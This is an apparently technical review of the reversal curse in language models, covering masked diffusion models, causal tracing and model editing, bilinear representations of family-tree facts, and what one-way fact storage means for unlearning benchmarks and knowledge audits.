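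Facts about companies and their chief executives gave a clearer case of the reversal curse. After training on "A's CEO is whom?", LLaDA correctly answered 77.78% of the reworded forward questions but less than 0.4% of the reverse ones. DiffER raised the reverse scores to just under 3%. He and colleagues blame an imbalance in the data. The second training stage may also have contributed, because for 50 passes it hid only the executive's name, so the model never practiced predicting the company from the executive.

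### Editing a fact from both sides

Model editing distinguishes these possibilities more clearly because the experimenter chooses which prediction to change. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* first applied causal tracing to LLaDA, hiding the subject instead of adding noise to it. The first attention layer moves information about the relation's wording to the visible entity's position, and early MLP layers then retrieve the fact. Restoring that attention layer and the next eight MLP layers recovered 94% of the effect. When the prompt showed the object and hid the subject, the same process started from the object.

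The network can look up a fact from either side, but the key it uses depends on the entity, the wording and the direction. The study calls a reverse prediction available if the architecture can express it, and a stored change reachable if the reverse query produces a key that triggers it.

The researchers tested this on BAKE's open reverse questions. The forward edit hides the object and changes the value stored under the subject's key. The two-sided edit also puts the new object into the sentence, hides the subject, and stores a value under the object's key. A fuller version fits each value to several copies of the sentence with parts of the relation hidden, so that other wordings can trigger that value.

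| Edit | LLaDA, reverse questions | Dream, reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35% | 20.26% |
| Forward only | 22.52% | 20.13% |
| Both sides | 42.03% | 72.97% |
| Both sides, with parts of the relation hidden | 63.24% | 83.57% |

The forward edit had almost no effect on reverse questions, as in autoregressive models, because these questions barely activated it. In LLaDA, reverse questions activated the edit at 0.08 of full strength, compared with 0.56 once there was a key for the object. Reworded forward questions activated it at about 0.6.

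These scores compare two candidate answers, so they don't measure how often an edited model would produce the right name unaided. In a separate test, which used only forward questions, the researchers let edited models answer freely, and most answers to reworded questions were still wrong.

### What this implies for left-to-right models

The result of the forward edit is compatible with Jeon and colleagues' finding that training on forward facts helps with reverse queries, because the model has to predict different things in each case. Random masking sometimes hides A and leaves B visible, which strengthens the link from B to A. The forward edit only ever hides B, so the model can fail to improve on reverse queries even though it has access to text on both sides.

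Left-to-right training on "A is B" has the same limitation, because it never trains the model to predict A with B in its context. Many autoregressive models also use RoPE, so they could share a stored link between positions if training created one. They lack the training signal to create that link, but masked fine-tuning can supply it.

The remaining failures of LLaDA and Dream suggest that this signal is necessary but not sufficient. The model must also retrieve the stored link when the cue appears in a new position and in new wording. An autoregressive model trained to predict A from B could still fail when a user phrases the question differently.

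## When recall works both ways, does the model hold one fact or two?

A model that answers forward and reverse queries equally well could be using one stored fact for both, or two facts that it learned separately. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases. Zhu and colleagues found nearly identical accuracy in the two directions when the training text stated facts in both orders, but a model that memorized each order separately would score the same.

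Correcting the model can show whether it holds one fact or two. Suppose Ruth Abara did not compose *Winter Harbour*, and a developer corrects the model's answer to "What did Ruth Abara compose?" If the model holds one fact, it should also stop naming her when asked who composed *Winter Harbour*. If it holds two, it will keep naming her until someone corrects the second.

Researchers have measured how far apart the model's internal states are when it answers the two queries, looked for a consistent mapping from one state to the other, and changed recall in one direction to see whether recall in the other changes too. The last test is the most direct because it is the only one that intervenes in the model.

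### Models that learned both directions

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the first two kinds of test on models that had learned to reverse facts through masking. Some were BERT-type masked models, and others were left-to-right models that had undergone masked fine-tuning, in which the prompt includes a copy of the text with gaps. The four data sets were the 20,000 facts about invented entities, the nonsense comparisons, the invented celebrities, and the categories of animals and objects with nonsense names.

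Reversal accuracy after next-token training was near 0% on all four, and both kinds of masking did better. The researchers also repeated the training on three of the data sets without ever hiding A:

| Facts | Masked model | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, if A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

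The first row comes from small models trained from scratch. In the other two rows, the masked model was a BERT with 340 million parameters and the left-to-right model was Gemma 3 with four billion, so part of the gap between the methods may come from other differences between the models.

In masked fine-tuning, the model had to write out the whole sentence, including A, but could copy A from the prompt. The zeros in the last column therefore fit a lack of practice in working out A from B, rather than in producing A.

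In another experiment, a masked model trained on forward sentences had to fill in A and the relation, but never B. It scored 0% on the forward query, which asks for B, even though B had been visible at every training step. Storing the fact as two separate entries would explain why each direction needs its own training, but a model with one shared fact might also fail if it had never learned to output B.

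The successful models had learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", which would have made the statement false.

### Distances and difference vectors

For the distance test, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activity of the inner neurons in each MLP layer (the key in the key-value picture) at the position where the model predicts the answer. They measured the cosine distance between the activity for the forward and reverse queries about the same fact, then averaged the results over 20 facts. Cosine distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

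The forward and reverse states were far apart in both kinds of model. In the masked model, the reverse of a fact was about as far from the forward version as an unrelated fact was.

Two states can be far apart and still be linked by a rule, such as the fixed step from a country to its capital in word vectors. The researchers looked for such a step between a fact and its reverse by subtracting the reverse state from the forward state. They did the same for pairs of different facts, then trained a linear classifier to recognize the differences from true reversals. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the masked model, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts that shared the same A.

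Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that both kinds of model store the reverse direction as an additional entry instead of deriving it from the forward one. This is reasonable, but the measurements are also compatible with a single shared fact. A forward query has to produce B from A, and a reverse query has to produce A from B, so the states at the answer position could differ a great deal even if both queries used the same stored information.

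The classifier is also a narrow test. Its authors acknowledge that it could miss a nonlinear mapping, but it could miss some linear ones too. Suppose the model turned every forward state into its reverse by rotating it a quarter turn:

| Forward state | Reverse state | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(1,-1)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(-1,0)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $(-1,0)$ | $(0,-1)$ | $(-1,1)$ |
| $(0,-1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(-1,-1)$ |

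The rule is consistent, but the differences point in four directions and average to zero, so the classifier has no common direction to find.

The two tests also give conflicting results on which model groups facts more strongly by entity. Measured by distance, the grouping is stronger after masked fine-tuning, but the classifier results suggest it is stronger in the masked model. At least one of the tests is probably a poor guide to how the models organize their facts.

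### One record for a whole family

The best evidence that a model can hold one fact and use it both ways comes from the family-tree models in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, which used ordinary next-token training. The data described 1,000 invented families of ten people, all with the same structure. Two couples each have a son and a daughter, one couple's daughter marries the other's son, and they have a son and a daughter. For half the families, the researchers left out 12 of the 36 facts, those about who someone's mother or father is. After reading that Jamie's son is Dalton, a model had to name Dalton's mother.

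The experiment used 27 models, three at each of nine levels of weight decay, and all of them learned the training facts perfectly. Some of the runs with weight decay of 1.0 or more also succeeded on the missing facts, but none of the runs below that level did. The failed runs still scored above zero because the question contains the family name and each family has only three mothers, so guessing among them would be right a third of the time.

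To find out what the successful models had learned, the researchers looked for a bilinear form in their internal states:

$$f_r(s,o)=s^\top M_r\,o$$

Here $s$ and $o$ are the model's vectors for the subject and object, taken from one layer at the last token of each name, and $M_r$ is a matrix for the relation $r$. The researchers fitted each matrix on 125 families so that true facts scored close to 1 and false ones close to 0, then tested it on 125 others. In a model that could reverse facts, the score identified the right relative more than 95% of the time in the best middle layers. Two simpler rules, which treat a relation as a fixed step or as a linear map from subject to object, were right at most about a third of the time. None of the three rules worked in a model that had failed to reverse facts.

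A bilinear form handles inverse relations neatly, because swapping the two people and transposing the matrix leaves the score unchanged:

$$s^\top M_r\,o=o^\top M_r^\top s$$

If $M_{\text{husband}}$ gives a high score to "Jamie's husband is Jacob", its transpose gives the same score to "Jacob's wife is Jamie". The model can learn what "wife" means from other families and apply it to its vectors for Jacob and Jamie, so it does not have to run a layer backwards. The two directions share those vectors.

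The researchers report that the transposed matrices acted as inverse relations, but this test adds little. The table of true "wife" facts is the transpose of the table of true "husband" facts, so their fitting method automatically produces transposed matrices. In a better test, they multiplied the matrices for "mother" and "husband" to see whether the product identified fathers. It did in the successful model, a result the fitting method doesn't guarantee.

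A matrix fitted to some families can work on others only if the vectors describe a person's place in the family in the same format for every family. The model can then store ten places per family and derive all 36 facts from them, including the ones missing from the training text.

### Changing one direction

A fitted matrix shows what researchers can read from a model's vectors, but the model may not use that information. The researchers therefore also edited the models. In each of 50 edits per model, they gave a woman a different husband from the same family by fine-tuning the output weights of one MLP layer. They then asked the model for the new husband's wife, his children, and the children's father.

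Successful and failing models both learned the new husband almost every time. The change usually carried over to the related facts in the successful models but almost never in the failing ones. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear score explained about 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over. Such a close fit is easier to get when many models either succeed or fail outright, so it is weak evidence about cases in between.

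Edits carried over best when made in layers 1 to 4, while the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. This suggests that an edit works best where the model is still building its description of a person. The check for side effects left out facts about the new husband, so the edit may have moved him to a new place in the tree or made his name interchangeable with the old husband's. In either case, editing one direction also changed the other.

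In large pre-trained models, by contrast, forward edits rarely carried over to open reverse questions on BAKE. This was true even in masked diffusion models, which can often recall facts in both directions. In the diffusion models, the edit wrote to the subject's key, which could explain why it rarely carried over. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* also tested a constrained form of fine-tuning that doesn't target a chosen key, and reverse scores fell slightly, from 22.35% to 19.94% in LLaDA and from 20.26% to 18.42% in Dream.

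Reading in both directions doesn't seem to change where an edit works best. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that edits are most effective at the same site as in left-to-right models, an early-to-middle MLP layer at the subject's last token.

The shared link that Jeon and colleagues describe is compatible with two entries, because it leads only from B to A.

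### Conflict, or different training?

The two studies don't contradict each other. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not edit their models, and the family-tree study did not use masking. What needs explaining is why next-token training failed on the invented entities, where almost every fact also appeared in reverse, but sometimes succeeded on the family trees. The models of Wang and Sun that worked with abstract concepts instead of names make a useful third case:

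| Data | How the facts fit together | Weight decay | Accuracy on unseen reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees | Families of identical shape | 1.0 or more | Nearly perfect in some runs |
| Abstract concepts | Random pairs | 0.25 | Mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 to 0.98 |
| Invented entities | Random pairs | None listed | Near 0% |

The structure of the data may be one reason. A model can replace 36 facts about a family tree with ten places in the tree, so a shared representation saves a lot of storage. With random pairs, it can at most avoid storing a second copy of each fact.

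Structure can't be the whole reason, because Wang and Sun's models also learned from random pairs. Those models trained for up to three million steps with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that could make a model less likely to store the two directions separately. Lampinen and colleagues, who created the data set of invented entities, list no weight decay for their models. This comparison suggests that weight decay and long training matter, but the experiments also differ in other ways, such as the number of relations.

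Practice at reversing facts in context is a less likely explanation. Each family's facts appeared in shuffled order in a single document, so the model could often see a fact while learning to predict its reverse. But an eighth of the documents about invented entities also contained both directions, and that wasn't enough.

Whether large pre-trained models have a similar bilinear structure is still unknown. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, looked for this structure in left-to-right, masked and diffusion models, using six relations between nouns, such as the one between "robin" and "bird". They fitted a matrix to each relation, then swapped the two words to see whether the prediction changed to the inverse relation. No pair of word meanings appeared in both orders in their data, so the fitting didn't guarantee the result. They found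 the models' vectors captured the properties of asymmetric relations only moderately well. Facts about particular people or works may behave differently from these relations between word meanings.

Researchers might be able to decide between these explanations by applying the editing test to models trained in all these ways. They could train small transformers on family trees and on random pairs, with next-token prediction and with masking, at several levels of weight decay. They would keep only the models that answer reverse queries correctly, change a fact in the forward direction by fine-tuning, and then ask for it in reverse.

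If edits carried over to the reverse query only in models trained on family trees, the structure of the data would be the likely cause of shared storage. If they also carried over for random pairs, but only at high weight decay, the pressure towards small weights would matter more. If they carried over after next-token training but not after masking on the same data, masking would seem to lead the model to store the fact twice. Each edit would need a control that checks the new object's other facts, because a model that had confused two names could also answer the reverse query correctly.

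## What does one-way storage mean for unlearning and knowledge audits?

Unlearning means further training or weight changes intended to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as personal data, copyrighted text or hazardous information. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RWKU* that European law gives people a right to be forgotten, and that retraining a large model without their data costs too much. If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, as Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect, a developer could remove one and leave the other.

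The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make the text to be forgotten less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes that text less probable, but limits how far the model can move from its original state. Some other methods train the model to refuse when the topic comes up, while others disrupt its internal activity.

Researchers usually test unlearning with questions that run in the same direction as the text to be forgotten. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) uses TOFU, a common benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, make it unlearn the pairs about a few authors, and then ask it about those authors.

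A TOFU question can look like a reverse query but be a forward query by the definition used here. *SAUL* (2026) includes one that gives an author's place and date of birth and asks for the author's name. The model learned the fact from that same question and its answer, so the birth details came before the name in training.

### What one-way storage predicts

The four-token model based on the analysis by Zhu, Huang and colleagues shows how unlearning a fact in one order could leave it intact in the other. Suppose training on both orders has raised the links from Abara to Harbour and from Harbour to Abara to 3, and every other link is 0. Each token then predicts the other with a probability of 0.87. Ten steps of gradient ascent of size 1 on the loss for "Abara Harbour" lower the forward probability to 0.03. They change only the Abara row, so the reverse probability stays at 0.87.

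Suppose that an invented person, Elin Marsh (A), secretly writes a blog called *Night Ferry* (B) and wants a model to forget this. The forward query is "Which blog does Elin Marsh write?" The reverse query is "Who writes *Night Ferry*?", which is more likely to expose her. A multiple-choice version of the reverse query offers four names, including hers.

The table gives the expected results after a developer suppresses one direction:

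| Order in the training text | Suppressed: from name to blog | Suppressed: from blog to name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first only | Forward: fails. Reverse: fails, as before. Multiple choice: near chance. | Forward: correct. Reverse: fails, as before. Multiple choice: often correct. |
| Both orders | Forward: fails. Reverse: correct. Multiple choice: uncertain. | Forward: correct. Reverse: fails. Multiple choice: often correct. |

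These are inferences from the earlier experiments. The second row assumes that the model learned both directions, which is reasonable because Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that models trained on both orders were almost equally accurate in each direction.

If the training text always put Marsh's name first, the reverse query fails both before and after unlearning, whichever direction the developer suppresses, so its failure isn't evidence that the fact was removed. If the text contained both orders, suppressing the forward direction could make the model pass a forward test of forgetting but still reveal her name to anyone who asks about the blog.

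Multiple-choice questions can also mislead. If the link from name to blog survives, the model can check each name against the title. If only the link from blog to name survives, the model could recall Marsh and pick her from the list, but it may not, as Lin and colleagues found with the description-first celebrities.

### Unlearned models tested in reverse

Few benchmarks test specific facts in reverse after unlearning, but two studies from 2026 do. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. For example, they asked how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart and, in reverse, which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of the model's answers revealed it.

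They applied six methods to a Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters, first using only direct questions about the disaster. They then repeated the unlearning with a fuller data set that included reverse questions. The table shows the share of facts that the model still revealed:

| Method | Direct-only training: direct | Direct-only training: reverse | Fuller training: direct | Fuller training: reverse |
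|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 12% | 24% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

After training on direct questions alone, three of the methods appeared to work on those questions but left nearly all the reverse answers intact. The other three also suppressed the reverse answers, so one-way forgetting isn't inevitable. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on facts to keep, did so partly by damaging the model, whose accuracy on general knowledge fell from 86% to 64%. JensUn and JensUn++ train the model towards a refusal, which may spread more easily to any question about the disaster.

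The fuller data set greatly reduced the reverse scores for every method except RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity. The data set also contained more varied facts for the model to keep, so the reverse questions may explain only part of the reduction.

This is an imperfect test of one-way storage. Every reverse question has the same topic as its answer, so the model can answer correctly without knowing the particular fact in the question. It may know that Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff without knowing that it took 73 seconds. For the same reason, learning to withhold one answer could suppress all 25 reverse facts.

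Another experiment indicates how often the same fact survives in both directions. Peleg and colleagues unlearned four topics in turn, covering 100 facts in total, using the fuller data. They also asked indirect questions, which leave out the topic's name and require an extra step of reasoning. After GradDiff, the Llama model revealed 13% of the facts through direct or indirect questions, 29% through reverse questions and 38% through any of them. About 4% therefore survived in both directions, as expected if survival in one were independent of survival in the other. The figures for PDU give a similar overlap of 5%.

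A model might fail to forget a reversed question simply because the wording is new. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, provide a control for this. They unlearned facts from Wikidata, such as capitals and film directors, using direct questions only. They then tested paraphrases of those questions as well as inverse questions. A score of 0 means that the model's answers contained every word of the correct ones, and 1 means that they contained none:

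| Model | Method | Direct | Paraphrased | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | None | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | None | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.364 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.322 |
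| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | NPO | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.730 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.562 |

Forgetting carried over almost completely to paraphrases but much less to inverse questions, so new wording alone doesn't explain the gap. Mistral answered inverse questions slightly better after gradient ascent than before. NEDS, the researchers' own method, which adds training to protect related facts, removed every direct answer but left some inverse ones.

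One exception was WISE, an editing method that suppressed inverse answers in Llama (0.445) more than direct ones (0.324). The scoring also can't distinguish forgetting from damage, because a model that produces gibberish gets a high score.

Both studies used real facts, and nobody knows in which orders the models had read them. The results fit the prediction for facts learned in both orders and resemble those on BAKE, where forward edits rarely changed the answers to open reverse questions. But the studies don't test the prediction for facts learned in only one order. An experiment with invented people could test both predictions, because the researchers would control the order.

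Jin and colleagues had already included reverse queries in 2024 as one of nine ways to draw out supposedly forgotten knowledge about 200 famous people. Reverse queries and multiple choice were among the more effective methods. This may be partly because they had the model write descriptions of each person and then unlearn those texts, in which most sentences probably began with the person's name.

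### Facts that imply the forgotten one

Even after a developer suppresses both directions of a fact, the model or a person using it may be able to work out the fact from others the model still remembers. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 100 invented people and 48 rules about families. For example, a model might forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but remember that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. Anyone who gets the two remembered facts from the model can infer the forgotten one.

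Researchers tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, from four models. To stop a model from inferring a single removed fact, they could need to remove more than ten others as well. None of the four unlearning methods could remove at least 80% of what was needed to block the inference while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts when it reached the 80% removal threshold.

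The study's rules include simple inversions, such as inferring "A's child is B" from "B's father is A". However, each relationship question names both people and asks how they are related, so the study doesn't test whether a model can name A when given only B.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, extended the idea to real facts and to clues that make a fact likely without proving it. They extracted related facts from the unlearned model and had another language model judge whether the target followed from them. They concluded that the usual tests overestimate forgetting. *OFMU* (2025) found that NPO also became less effective on TOFU when questions needed two or three steps or were in another language.

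### Auditing what a model knows

The same problem affects audits of models that have not been through unlearning. Suppose a regulator asks a model for the home address of everyone on a list. If the training text was a property register that listed each address before the resident's name, the model might fail every question and still name the resident when given an address. This follows from the experiments with invented facts, though the studies described here did not test it on personal data.

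Audits of hazardous knowledge often use multiple-choice questions. Jin and colleagues describe one such benchmark, WMDP, which has 4,157 questions written by experts. A model's score on these questions doesn't show whether it could produce the answers without seeing the options.

Free recall can also understate what a model knows, since Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions were harder than forward ones only when the model had to produce the answer itself. Even a small change in format can affect the score. After Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 to say it didn't know about a person, its score fell from 76.4% to 13.4% on ordinary questions, but only from 85.9% to 72.7% on fill-in-the-blank sentences from Wikipedia.

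For memorized text, the forward direction is the right one to test first. Auditors usually give the model the beginning of a passage and compare its continuation with the original. An auditor who instead asked GPT-4 for the preceding sentence would miss nearly everything it had memorized of *Pride and Prejudice*. A forward test can still miss memorized text if it starts in the wrong place, because a model may need the title or opening words to begin reproducing the text. Masked diffusion models such as LLaDA need tests in both directions.

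A model that fails all these tests may still contain the information. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that a single round of unlearning left a model's internal representations largely intact.

### Finding the documents behind an answer

Data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a model's answer. A developer could use it to decide which documents to leave out when training the next model. But Berglund and colleagues note that influence functions, one attribution method, give much higher scores to passages that state a fact in the same order as the query, so the choice of query affects which documents are found.

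If the developer traces only the answer to "Which blog does Elin Marsh write?", documents that mention *Night Ferry* before her name may get low influence scores. Removing only the high-scoring documents would leave the text the next model needs to answer "Who writes *Night Ferry*?" A passage with a low score has little effect on the traced answer, but it may still state the fact.

Tracing both the forward and reverse answers would reduce this risk. A text search for documents that contain both names would also help, because it ignores their order. But it would miss documents that refer to her or the blog in other words.

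### What a complete audit would take

For each fact, auditors would need to question the model before and after unlearning, because a failure means little if the model never knew the answer. They would ask:

- forward and reverse questions in several wordings, with no answer options;
- multiple-choice questions in both directions;
- the same questions with and without intermediate reasoning, which can help a model find a reversed fact;
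- indirect questions that the model might answer from related facts;
- questions about facts it should keep, especially other facts about the same person.

The last group matters because suppressing a fact can also make the model less accurate on related facts. After direct-only unlearning of the Challenger disaster, the Llama model's accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%, depending on the method.

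Testing a small set of facts takes a modest amount of computing time. Peleg and colleagues used 25 facts, three types of question and 15 variants of each, which makes 1,125 questions about the facts to be forgotten. Evaluating one topic took about 45 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for the unlearning. Adding a multiple-choice version, a run with reasoning and a baseline for every question would multiply the number of questions by eight, to 9,000.

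Asking more questions also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts the worst result across several wordings, which tests forgetting more strictly than a single question does, but a lucky guess can then look like remaining knowledge. If a model that had never learned a fact could guess it 1% of the time, and the guesses were independent, it would be right at least once in 45 questions about 36% of the time. With 15 multiple-choice questions of four options each, the chance would be about 99%. Auditors should therefore compare average multiple-choice accuracy with chance, and compare the open answers with those of a model that never saw the fact.

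Writing the questions may take more work than running them. Auditors need to find out or guess how the training text expressed each fact, and each reverse question needs a definite answer.
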